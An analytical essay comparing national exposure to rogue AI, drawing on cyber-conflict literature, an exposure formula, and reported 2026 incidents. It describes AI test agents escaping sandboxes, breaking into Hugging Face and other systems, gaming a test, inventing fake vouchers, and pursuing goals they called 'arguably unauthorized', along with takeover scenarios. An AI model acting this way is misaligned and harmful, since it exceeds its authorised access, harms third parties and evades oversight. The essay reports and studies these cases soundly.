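# Digital dependence and unequal national exposure to rogue AI

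## The glass house argument and the threat of rogue AI

The glass house argument is that a more networked society is more vulnerable to harm done through computers than a less networked rival, because more of what it does depends on them. American officials and scholars made this argument in the 2010s, mostly about the United States and with hostile governments in mind. A rogue AI, by contrast, is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and against their intentions, whatever the cause. Very few writers have asked directly whether the most automated countries also have the most to lose from one. Answering that question requires combining the older literature on cyber conflict with the newer literature on AI, and many of the links between them are inferences.

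### The argument, step by step

Eric Rosenbach, a former assistant secretary of defense, told a Senate subcommittee in *Living in a Glass House* (2017) that the United States was significantly more vulnerable to cyberattack than North Korea, where most people have no internet connection. He added that open democracies are easier targets for foreign propaganda than China, Russia or North Korea, whose governments often censor the domestic internet and put firewalls at the border.

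A year later, *Strengths Become Vulnerabilities* (Goldsmith and Russell, 2018) made the argument at greater length. Goldsmith is a Harvard law professor, and Stuart Russell was a British official on loan to Harvard, not the Berkeley AI researcher of the same name who is mentioned later. They discuss six American strengths that they think digital networks have turned into weaknesses, including free speech, open government and light regulation. The most relevant here is connectedness, and their reasoning about it is roughly as follows.

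Every system a country connects to the internet is another target for outsiders. Software nearly always has flaws, private firms own most American networks, and the internet lets outsiders attack from anywhere. Goldsmith and Russell, however, write only that connectedness "roughly correlates with vulnerability".

How much a break-in matters, though, depends on whether a hospital or bank can keep working without its computers. *America Is Digitally Fragile — and Our Adversaries Know It*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, focuses on this dependence. It distinguishes systems that computers merely help from systems that depend on them, and argues that a failure in power, water, telecoms, finance or health care can now spread to the others faster than operators can respond. It supports this argument with an imagined crisis over Taiwan but gives no measurements.

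Retaliation also risks escalation, because it invites a further attack, which does more harm to the more digitally dependent side. Goldsmith and Russell think this explains why the United States so often holds back, despite its superb hackers and the strongest armed forces in the world. Most of the operations against it fall below the threshold at which international law permits military force, and the tools are cheap enough for a weak opponent to keep attacking.

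The starkest comparison is between the United States and North Korea. American hackers have few options in North Korea because it has little digital information to steal and little digital infrastructure to degrade. By contrast, the hack of Sony, which Washington blamed on North Korea, cost the company up to $35 million, and North Korean hackers would reportedly have stolen $1 billion from the New York Federal Reserve in 2016 but for a spelling mistake. These sums are tiny for an economy of America's size, but they suggest that a poor state can hurt a rich one cheaply and offer it very little to hit in return.

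The best evidence for the escalation step comes from 2012, when attackers flooded the websites of American banks with junk traffic. According to CyberScoop's *Clapper* (2017), the attacks hit 46 banks and other financial institutions, kept hundreds of thousands of customers out of their online accounts, and cost the victims tens of millions of dollars. American intelligence agencies traced the attacks to Iran. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, later described a National Security Council meeting at which officials had options for a cyberattack ready and their first instinct was to use them. Treasury Secretary Tim Geithner objected that the banks might not withstand Iranian retaliation, so officials dropped the idea and instead asked American allies to help dismantle the network of hijacked machines.

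This is good evidence, but it is one man's recollection five years later. Goldsmith and Russell acknowledge that the White House may have been protecting the nuclear talks with Iran. The Iran Times, retelling a Washington Post account, reports that officials dismissed the idea of hacking into Iran's network as too provocative, which shows concern about starting a conflict but not clearly about losing one. Clapper also gave different reasons for restraint after the Sony hack. In AP's *Intel chief* (2015), he cited concern about repercussions, but two years later he emphasized lawyers' objections to routing an attack through a third country. Fear of retaliation was probably one of several reasons for restraint.

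Senator John McCain drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same years. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Foreign Cyber Threats to the United States* (2019), the transcript of a hearing he chaired in January 2017, he blames American indecision for teaching adversaries that the reward for attacking outweighs the risk. If he was right, some of America's losses came from a failure to punish attackers, and a bolder government would have reduced them without making the country less dependent on computers. Those losses are a poor guide to the threat from AI, but losses caused by dependence may be a good one, since a bank that cannot run without its servers is in trouble whatever brings them down.

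Goldsmith and Russell do not argue that the costs of digitalisation exceed its benefits, and they admit that they cannot measure the costs or weigh them against the benefits. They write mainly about what they call soft operations: espionage, propaganda, the publication of stolen documents, and low-level disruption such as ransomware. Their essay contains almost no evidence about different kinds of loss, such as a week without payments or electricity.

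### Rogue AI, loss of control and exposure

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software, accounts or the internet. Loss of control is the event or process by which people lose the ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* (2026) reports similar wording from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which describes a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

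Other definitions are much narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) considers only cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An earlier piece by the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is narrower still. *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines a potentially rogue AI as one that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. That definition is little help in comparing countries, because most of the differences between them would disappear in such a catastrophe.

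The broader definition also includes cases where people lose control but no AI gains it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that disruption alone can cause this. If an agent scrambles a power company's switching records, for example, the engineers can no longer run the grid, even if the agent is not running it either. An AI can therefore be "rogue" without malice or any particular internal process, since a badly chosen training goal or careless permissions are enough.

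Exposure is the loss a country should expect from a given loss-of-control event, after accounting for its defences and fallbacks. Digital dependence is narrower. It is the share of an essential function that stops or goes wrong when its computers or AI systems do. The glass house argument tends to conflate the two. Exposure also depends on reach, the chance that the event gets into a country's systems; fallback, the share of the function that can continue by other means, such as cash or manual control; and recovery time, how long the function stays impaired. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes a related distinction for countries at war, between the chance that someone deploys an AI system with the wrong goals and the harm that follows if they do.

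A country's expected loss depends on how likely a failure is to get in as well as how much damage it would do. In a hypothetical example, a failure would stop 90 per cent of payments in a highly automated country and 30 per cent in its less automated neighbour, with the same fallbacks and recovery time in both. If the failure is equally likely to get into either country, the automated one should expect three times the loss, relative to its size. But if the neighbour's banks run old software with known holes, making the failure three times as likely to get in there, the two countries should expect the same loss relative to their size.

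### What changes when no government is attacking

In July 2026, agents undergoing cybersecurity tests at OpenAI got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), OpenAI's investigation found that the agents used exposed credentials and other security holes to run code on dozens of servers, and took full control of one. OpenAI said the break-in did not affect customer data or the availability of the service. In February, Bengio and colleagues had judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control in their strict sense. The break-in does not meet that definition, since people regained control, but it does fit the broader one. It also looks quite unlike the attacks that Goldsmith and Russell had in mind.

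No rival government picked the target. OpenAI called the agents' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the test. Iran, by contrast, may have attacked American banks in response to American financial sanctions, which the Council on Foreign Relations' record of the case says would have been proportionate. Governments choose whom to harm, and usually how much. Sam Visner, a former National Security Agency official, told CyberScoop he wondered whether Iran would have seen itself as having a stake in the stability of the international monetary system. Such a stake gives a government a reason to limit its attacks, and a rogue AI can't be assumed to have one.

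Some of the United States' trouble with hackers comes from having capable enemies, and that source of exposure ought to shrink when the threat is an AI system with no country of its own. Exposure then depends on where people have put the AI and what they let it do. Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources and channels the AI can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. On that account, even a country with no enemies can raise its exposure by letting AI agents act freely in its banks and power companies.

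Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) take this idea further in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and capability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a simple malfunction, so giving AI systems the right goals would not remove the danger. They expect economic and strategic pressure to push society into this state. Their argument is about the closest in the AI literature to the glass house argument, though they write about society as a whole and do not rank countries.

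The fear of retaliation, the step in the glass house argument with the best evidence, also does not apply to rogue AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that deterrence needs an adversary who can perceive a threat, weigh the costs and change course. An AI system that can copy itself and secure its own computing power may do none of this, and sanctions, lawsuits and even force may lose their effect on it. Geithner's 2012 objection then has no counterpart. A government might hesitate to shut down a rogue system because it fears for the services that run on it, but it need not fear a counterattack by a state behind the system, because there is no such state.

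A mistake about who is responsible could still lead to escalation. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July and did not publicly disclose its own part until 21 July. A five-day delay like that does limited harm between two companies, but it could allow a conflict to escalate between two nuclear powers if one side's servers appeared to be attacking the other's.

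A military system could also start as a state's weapon and become a rogue AI. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns about weapons that plan and execute cyber operations with full autonomy, and about losing control of them. An escaped weapon would presumably still have the target list its makers gave it, so the old expectations about which country gets hit would partly hold. The threat of retaliation might make a government hesitate to launch the weapon, but it would have much less effect after the launch.

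The last big difference is that foreign hackers have to get in from outside, while a rogue AI may start on a server in the country it harms, with valid accounts. According to Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley researcher, told a summit audience that OpenAI had lost control of a big chunk of its own computing infrastructure to the same agents. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), so a rogue system built on that technology would most likely start in one of those two countries. The national firewall that Rosenbach credited with shielding China does not protect it against an agent already inside the country.

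Other countries are also exposed. Almost all of them get advanced AI through cloud services and other remote connections, so a failure in California could reach them through an account that a ministry or bank pays for. It could also reach them through an AI that nobody there had chosen to use. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* (2026) lists among the year's breaches a June 2026 incident in which an OpenAI research agent accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The entry mentions no damage, but the agent crossed a border without any state having sent it.

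There is also a respectable case for the reverse of the glass house pattern. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts that because governments differ widely in their ability to audit and monitor AI, countries will be unevenly exposed, with those that adopt other people's systems especially vulnerable. Heavily automated countries tend to have more engineers who can spot a misbehaving system and remove it. North Korea avoids much of this risk because it has few digital systems to break and few connections to the outside. A country that runs its payments and public records on foreign cloud services, but employs only a handful of people who understand them, has neither that isolation nor America's engineers, so it might well fare worse than the United States.

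It is therefore unclear whether more automated countries are more exposed to a rogue AI once their defences and fallbacks are taken into account, and the glass house argument alone cannot settle the question. If they are more exposed, the gap could be a few per cent or something like the difference between the United States and North Korea.

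## Choosing which kind of AI failure to compare countries on

A country's exposure to AI failure can vary greatly with the kind of failure, so nobody can rank countries without first specifying the kind. Suppose one country has handed much of its power grid and payments to AI systems but maintains its servers well. Its neighbour uses almost no AI but leaves thousands of government servers open to the internet with weak passwords. An AI agent searching the internet for systems to break into would probably do more damage in the neighbour. A fault in the AI that runs the grid would hurt only the first country, and a global AI takeover would hurt both about equally.

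At least four kinds of failure need separate treatment. An agent may stray from its task into someone else's systems. Agents may spread across the internet and keep running after people try to stop them. AI that a country has put in charge of essential functions may fail, or the country may become unable to withdraw it. And an AI takeover might be so severe that no country's fallbacks matter. The incidents of 2026 are examples of the first kind. For the others there are only arguments and scenarios, many of them in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how governments should handle very advanced AI.

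### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, place loss-of-control events on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop both the AI's further actions and the damage it has already set off. They compare interrupting an event to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones back up. Persistence therefore differs from recovery time, since engineers might stop a rogue system within an hour and still need months to restore what it broke.

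Stix and colleagues then divide events into three degrees. A Deviation does limited harm and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and does the greatest possible harm, such as human extinction. They don't count Deviations as loss of control, although many would meet the broader definition.

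The line between a Deviation and Bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion in economic losses. Stix and colleagues based this on a 2011 American government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. In the United States, $1.4 billion is about 0.005 per cent of a year's economic output, but in a country that produces $20 billion a year it is 7 per cent. Because the same loss could be minor for one country and a national emergency for another, it makes more sense to compare losses as a share of each country's output.

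The two axes are also less independent than they look, because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. Their graph therefore can't show an event that is severe but brief. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate a cost. When a scenario didn't specify a location, they assumed it happened in the United States, which is also where most of the literature sets such scenarios. The axes are useful for describing events, but the 12 scenarios are not evidence about which country would lose most.

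### Agents that stray and agents that spread

A straying agent is still working on a task that someone gave it, but it enters systems that nobody authorised it to use. So far, such events have been low in severity and persistence. The harm to a country depends mainly on how many of its systems an agent can reach and get into, and on what those systems do. An agent doing the same task would cause embarrassment if it got into a page of old statistics, but could cause a disaster if it got into the controls of a dam.

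Spreading agents are more persistent by definition. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a single person could cause this kind of failure by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. They expect such an agent to steal money to pay for its operations, somewhat as North Korea's hackers do, and to copy itself into scattered data centres. A runaway military cyber agent would also belong in this group.

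Spreading agents would presumably do the most harm in countries with many poorly maintained computers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that power and water systems can run for years or decades on software with known flaws, because operators can't easily interrupt them or because the software's maker has gone out of business. A country can have this problem without using any AI. Its exposure depends on how quickly its organisations repair old software and find and remove intruders.

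Experts disagree about whether agents could spread this way soon. *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026), an AP story published by Business Standard, reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, considers this unlikely any time soon, because today's best models need huge data centres to run and few places in the world could host them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of new technologies, replies that an agent could rent computing power from a cloud company or run on a customer's account without the customer noticing. The original developer could not then switch it off.

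Thickstun's objection seems strong for now, but it makes the location of computing power very important. Since the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, most copies of an escaped frontier model would probably run on machines that answer to Washington or Beijing, including some in other countries. These two governments would therefore be closest to where the trouble starts, but they could also shut down most of those machines, and other countries would have to rely on them to do so. They may not keep that control, because according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those behind the July break-in. An open-source model still needs powerful hardware, but its developer can't recall the copies that other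 people have downloaded.

### AI that a country cannot withdraw

The third event can happen without an intruder, through a process that Hendrycks and colleagues call self-reinforcing dependence. It starts with AI writing emails and handling routine administration. As AI improves, companies let it run projects, then departments, then supply chains too complicated for any person to follow. Work speeds up, so people need still more AI to keep up. A company that insists on human decisions falls behind its competitors and either gives in or goes out of business. Armed forces face similar pressure, because a military without AI would be outmatched by one that has it.

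In the end, essential services can't run without AI, and the people who used to run them have lost the skills to take over. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without causing immense harm. People keep the AI running because they fear what would happen if they stopped, so it doesn't have to resist or seize anything.

The harm here depends largely on a country's digital dependence and its fallback options. If the AI that balances supply and demand on a power grid starts making expensive mistakes, a country whose engineers regularly practise running the grid by hand can turn the system off and put up with a few bad weeks. A country whose engineers retired years ago may have to leave the faulty system running, because a blackout would be even worse. The failure is then more severe and more persistent in the second country, even though the software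 and the fault are identical.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer no measurements to support this argument. It also assumes that competition punishes anyone who keeps people in charge, which is less true where a regulator imposes the same rule on everyone. Hindustan Times reports that several American banks are restricting what their own agents can access and reviewing how to stop them. It also reports that India's central bank has proposed that the institutions it regulates be able to override, suspend or deactivate a model. Such rules could interrupt self-reinforcing dependence in banking, provided that the institutions keep enough trained staff to do the work after a model is shut off. Such dependence may be harder to stop in the armed forces, because no regulator stands above the competitors.

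### A takeover that leaves no country standing

Of the possible routes to a takeover, Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this speeds up progress only tenfold, ten years of development would take one year, and the researchers' safeguards might fall too far behind to catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues think that losing control would be the default outcome of a full-speed recursion, though this is a judgement that nobody has tested.

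In an event this severe, digital dependence hardly matters. The simplest catastrophe that Hendrycks and colleagues describe ends with biological weapons, and having few computers does not protect a country from them. A less complete takeover might spare some remote places, but geography would matter more than digital dependence. Countries do differ in how likely they are to start the event. Stix and colleagues note that one country, or a few, could set off a Strict loss of control that affects every country alike. Countries could therefore be ranked by how likely they are to cause a takeover, but that ranking would measure their danger to others, and the glass house argument would have little to do with it.

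### The incidents of 2026

The direct evidence comes from AI agents that strayed. The main sources are OpenAI's account of its own agents, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the *Incident Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) covers the Australian case. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search of 141,000 test transcripts had missed. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases.

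| Date (2026) | Developer of the model | Victim | Victim's country | Known harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic | An unnamed third party | Not disclosed | The model read a user's personal information | Hindustan Times |
| April to July | Anthropic | A company with the same name as a fictional target | Not disclosed | The model took login details and reached several hundred rows of company data | Anthropic |
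| April to July | Anthropic | 15 systems that ran a malicious software package, including a security company's | Not disclosed | The model stole the security company's login details and used them to get further in | Anthropic |
| April to July | Anthropic | A company with a poorly secured online application | Not disclosed | Unauthorised access, which the model ended by itself | Anthropic |
| June | OpenAI | Medicare statistics portal | Australia | The agent opened non-public files but no confidential patient data, and officials took the portal offline | UA.News |
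| 9 July | OpenAI | A customer's application on Modal, a cloud service | Not disclosed | The agent took control of the application and used it as a base | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face | United States | Agents took limited private data and many login details | OpenAI |
| 25–28 July | Anthropic and OpenAI, in tests run by AISI | An open-source software project and people connected with it | Not disclosed | AISI found no real-world harm | AISI |

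Nothing in these accounts suggests a loss near $1.4 billion, so all of these incidents would be Deviations. They are also a small share of all reported incidents. According to Hindustan Times, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. Most of these are presumably much less serious than a break-in, and some of the increase may come from people paying more attention.

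The agents' task led them to Hugging Face, because they were searching its datasets for the answers to OpenAI's hacking test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and these made up 93 per cent of the problems that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The break-in didn't improve their scores. Many agents already had the right answer and kept going because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A government choosing targets for their strategic value would have had little reason to start with a library of AI datasets.

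In one of Anthropic's tests, the fictional company that the model was supposed to attack happened to share its name with a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, it found the real company online and attacked that instead.

Weak security also determined the outcome in some of the cases. Anthropic writes that its models relied on basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and found no complex flaws. In one test, a model that couldn't reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company, which stood out because its application was easy to enter. This is the closest thing to evidence about whom an agent attacks when its task doesn't specify a victim.

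Two cases look a little like the glass house argument on the scale of a single organisation. The security company got into trouble because its scanner automatically installed and ran new software packages, including the malicious one. In AISI's tests, by contrast, a person read the code that an agent was trying to slip into the open-source project and refused it, even after the agent had invented several people to vouch for it. But automation also limited the damage in the first case, because the public registry's security system removed the malicious package after about an hour.

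There is no sign that national digital dependence affected who became a victim, except that a victim needs to be online. The evidence could hardly show such an effect, since most of the victims' countries are unknown. Even for Hugging Face, an American company, OpenAI's timeline mentions servers in four regions. Most of the incidents also happened in hacking tests run by American companies or a British institute, so the pattern reflects where people test AI more than which countries are exposed.

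Dependence would have mattered more for the size of the harm. Australian officials could take the Medicare portal offline because it held statistics. If the agent had got into the system that pays doctors, shutting that system down would have done a good deal more harm, and how much would have depended on whether anyone could still pay them another way. Australia also had little chance to respond early, because OpenAI didn't tell the authorities until September.

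### Were these just careless tests?

Sceptics think these incidents show careless testing and tell us little about rogue AI. In the AP story carried by Business Standard, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the agents did what their developers had trained them to do and the test environments had extremely lax security. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, called the Hugging Face break-in negligence. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt.

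Considerable evidence supports the negligence reading. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access when they did, and it considers the July cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' goals. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, switched off some safety filters and didn't explicitly forbid them to deceive people. Better test design would probably have prevented many of these incidents.

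The publicity theory is much weaker. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. AISI is a government body that sells no models, and its report does not make it look good.

But careless testing doesn't explain everything the agents did. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (the match between what developers want and what the model does) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", yet treated reaching its goal as what mattered most. In AISI's tests, a faulty prompt sometimes misled the agent into thinking it couldn't solve the task by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything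 they needed. Anthropic is now most concerned about the reckless behaviour of its Mythos 5 model, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

Both sides are probably partly right. An AI system can still be rogue when the test was careless, but the sceptics have a good point about frequency. If most incidents come from careless set-ups, the number could fall quickly as laboratories improve their tests, and extrapolating from the summer of 2026 would be a mistake. Reach would then depend partly on how careful foreign developers are, which a country like Australia can do little to change by itself.

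### The event to use in a comparison

The best test of the glass house argument is a failure of AI that runs a country's own essential functions. The harm from such a failure depends directly on the country's digital dependence and fallbacks, and it could be large without being so large that the differences between countries disappear. The main drawback is that the table includes no failure of this kind, so any estimate has to rest on how services would work without their AI.

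AI agents that spread between computers make a good second test. They could damage ordinary computers as well as AI systems, so a country that has digitised its banks and power grid but uses little AI would still be exposed. Countries could easily rank differently on the two tests, and averaging the rankings would hide why.

Whichever kind of failure is chosen, the comparison should assume the same event in every country. For example, one could assume that the AI in each country's payment system becomes unusable for a week, and estimate what share of payments would stop. The chance of such an outage in each country should be estimated separately. Combining the two estimates might give the same score to a country with excellent security and no cash as to one with poor security and plenty of cash, although the first needs a fallback and the second needs better security.

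## Measuring how much a country depends on computers and AI

A country's exposure depends on several things that can pull in different directions, whether the threat is a failure of the AI that runs its essential functions or agents that spread between computers. One formula combines them:

exposure = R × Σ (w × D × (1 − F) × T)

R is reach, w is the weight of a function such as payments or electricity, D is digital dependence, F is fallback and T is recovery time. The Σ means calculating the part in brackets for each function and adding the results. The formula is a version of the usual risk estimate, which multiplies the chance of an event by the harm it would do. None of the published indices discussed below uses this formula.

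### The terms and their scale

Reach (R) is a probability, so if a spreading agent has an even chance of getting into a country's systems, R is 0.5. Putting R outside the sum assumes that the event reaches either every function or none. This is crude, since an agent might get into a bank but not the power grid, but it keeps the chance of a failure separate from the damage.

A function's weight is its share of everything the country needs to keep going, and the weights add up to 1. If payments make up a tenth of the total, w for payments is 0.1. Electricity is harder to weigh because other functions depend on it. Terebrate's *Book Review* (2013) discusses a book that puts the power grid ahead of the rest of America's 18 critical sectors, which include banking and food. The reviewer, who once ran the US Army's computer emergency response centre, was sceptical at first but decided that the other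 sectors would all fail without power. The weight for electricity should therefore reflect what stops in a blackout, which is much more than what power companies earn. But a bank's closure in a blackout shouldn't count under both electricity and payments.

If half the containers at a country's ports can't move without scheduling software, D for ports is 0.5. Computer failures and AI failures need separate ratings. A bank may depend heavily on computers but little on AI, so its D could be 0.8 for an agent that wrecks ordinary servers and 0.2 for a faulty AI model.

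Fallback (F) is the share of the stopped activity that can be replaced by other means. If shops can take cash for four fifths of the card payments that fail, F is 0.8 and a fifth of the loss remains.

Recovery time, T, is in days, so if card payments return after five days, T is 5. Many services come back gradually, and one that returns at a steady pace over ten days counts as about five full days lost. Because the weights add up to 1, exposure is also in days. An exposure of 1 means the country should expect to lose the equivalent of one full day of everything essential.

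R, D and F each take the value 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 0.8 (high), because the evidence rarely supports a finer scale. The scale leaves out 0 and 1 because few functions are perfectly safe or certain to fail completely.

The table applies the formula to two invented countries with only two functions each.

| | Automated country | Less automated neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Payments (w = 0.4) | D 0.8, F 0.2, T 3 days | D 0.5, F 0.8, T 10 days |
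| Electricity (w = 0.6) | D 0.8, F 0.5, T 2 days | D 0.5, F 0.5, T 10 days |
| Loss if the event gets in | 1.25 days | 1.9 days |
| Exposure | 0.25 days | 0.95 days |

In the automated country, payments contribute 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 3, or about 0.77 days, and electricity contributes 0.48. Multiplying the total by the reach of 0.2 gives an exposure of 0.25 days. The neighbour depends less on computers for both functions but has almost four times the exposure, because the event is more likely to get into its systems and repairs take longer. If the automated country had its neighbour's reach and recovery times, its exposure would rise to about 2.5 days and the glass house argument would hold.

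On this scale, raising D from low to high multiplies the loss by four, while raising T from a day to a month multiplies it by thirty. Countries therefore can't be ranked by dependence alone if they differ a lot in how fast they recover.

The results are also quite sensitive to rating mistakes. If a country has medium ratings for R, D and F, and all three are one step off, its true exposure could be about four times higher than the estimate or about sixteen times lower. Even the gap between the two countries in the table could come from a couple of slightly wrong ratings, so a small difference between two real countries means little.

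### Sensitivity and vulnerability

In *Power and Interdependence*, first published in 1977, the political scientists Keohane and Nye (2012) draw a similar distinction between a country's sensitivity and its vulnerability to an outside event. Sensitivity is how much the event harms the country before it changes its policies. Vulnerability is how much harm remains even after it has changed them.

Their main example is oil. Two countries that each import 35 per cent of their oil may look equally sensitive to a price rise. If one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other can't, the second is more vulnerable. They also imagine a country that at first suffers more than its neighbours from an outside shock, then adopts a new policy that cuts its costs almost to nothing. That country is the most sensitive of the group but the least vulnerable. A heavily automated country with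 excellent engineers might recover in the same way after an AI failure.

Keohane and Nye plot each country's costs over time and treat the area under the line as its total sensitivity. The exposure formula similarly gives the area of a rectangle with height D × (1 − F) and width T.

The two sets of terms match only approximately. D mostly concerns sensitivity, while F and T relate more to vulnerability. But cash that people already have at home softens the first day of a payments failure, before any government acts, so it reduces sensitivity too. Vulnerability also includes the cost of adjusting, which the formula ignores. If the army has to drive banknotes around the country for a week, F may be high, but the fallback is expensive. Anyone rating F should note such costs separately.

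Their warning about imports also applies to AI. In their example, the United States imported about 85 per cent of its bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. That figure alone couldn't show that the country was vulnerable to the exporters, because nobody knew how much time and money it would take to find a substitute. Similarly, AI adoption figures alone can't show that a country is vulnerable.

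The politics are different with a rogue AI. Keohane and Nye want to explain bargaining, and in their account the less dependent side has leverage because it would lose less if the relationship broke down. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who studies cyber conflict, uses similar logic in a rule that defines strength as the ratio of two risks, most naturally read as the risk a country poses to its rival and the risk its rival poses to it. By this rule, a country with few hackers can be strong if its rival can do very little to it in return.

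Both ideas suit a contest between governments. Against a rogue AI, Denning's ratio reduces to the risk the country itself faces, which the exposure formula estimates.

### How earlier rankings treated dependence

The best-known attempt to score dependence is in *Cyber War* (2010) by Richard Clarke, who advised the White House on cyber security, and Robert Knake. The book gives countries points for offence, defence and low dependence on computers, then adds them up. North Korea scores higher than the United States. The totals usually quoted are 18 for North Korea and 11 for the United States, though anyone relying on them should check them against the book.

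The table fits the book's wider argument. The Dish's *Our Cyber-War Defenses* (2012) quotes Clarke and Knake's judgement that the United States was "far more vulnerable to cyber war than Russia or China", because it depended more on computer-controlled systems and had failed to build national defences. CP's *North Korea*, an analysis for the website NK News, reports that some experts consider North Korea the strongest cyber power because it lacks internet connections.

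Clarke and Knake deserve credit for counting dependence, but their table is a poor guide to rogue AI. It gives points for offence, which doesn't help a country whose own systems have failed. It also adds the points together, so low dependence makes up for weak defences by a fixed amount, however much damage those defences would allow. The exposure formula multiplies the terms instead, so the effect of weak defences grows with how much there is to break. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Book Review*, found much good information in the book alongside fear-mongering and hyperbole, which is another reason to treat the scores as a rough illustration.

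The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, reached nearly the opposite result in 2021. According to TelecomTV's *New report says China and Russia are not the cyber superpowers*, the IISS judged countries in seven categories and sorted them into three tiers, with the United States alone at the top. One category is "cyber empowerment and dependence". Combining the two makes sense in a study of national power, since a country that does everything by computer becomes faster and richer but can also fail in new ways. Because the category covers both the benefits and the risks, a single judgement on it can't serve as a rating for D.

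The IISS put North Korea in the bottom tier, level with Indonesia and Malaysia. NK News reports that the IISS considered the country's operations unsophisticated and its skilled hackers too few, and that other experts thought this underestimated them. OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power* also found some of the placements surprising, including Iran's in the bottom tier. But North Korea's positions in the two rankings differ mostly because the rankings measure different things. Clarke and Knake score a country higher if it depends little on computers, while the IISS mainly assesses a country's cyber capabilities.

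Harvard's index has the most detailed published method of the three. *National Cyber Power Index 2020* (Voo, Hemani and colleagues, 2020) scores 30 countries on seven objectives that governments pursue by cyber means, from spying to setting technical standards. It uses 32 indicators of how much a government wants to achieve these objectives and 27 of how capable it is. The top five countries are the United States, China, Britain, Russia and the Netherlands. Voo and colleagues found too little reliable data on many of North Korea's capabilities, so they asked experts for assessments.

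An earlier primer for the index, the Belfer Center's *Reconceptualizing Cyber Power*, observes that greater dependence on cyberspace gives malicious actors more opportunity to disrupt people's lives. But Voo and colleagues list only government strategies, defence and offence, resources, private companies, the workforce and innovation as things they measure, and leave out dependence. This is reasonable for a measure of power, but a country could rank first in their index and still have the most to lose from such disruption.

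The index's defence scores are more useful, because good defences should reduce reach and perhaps recovery time. The Record's *Harvard researchers say these countries have the greatest cybersecurity skills* reports that China came first for defence in 2020. In the 2022 edition, according to SecureWorld's *Top 30 National Cyber Power Index*, the United States came third, behind Australia and Ukraine. Ukraine's score rose because of its response to the Russian invasion, so a country's defence rating can go out of date within two years.

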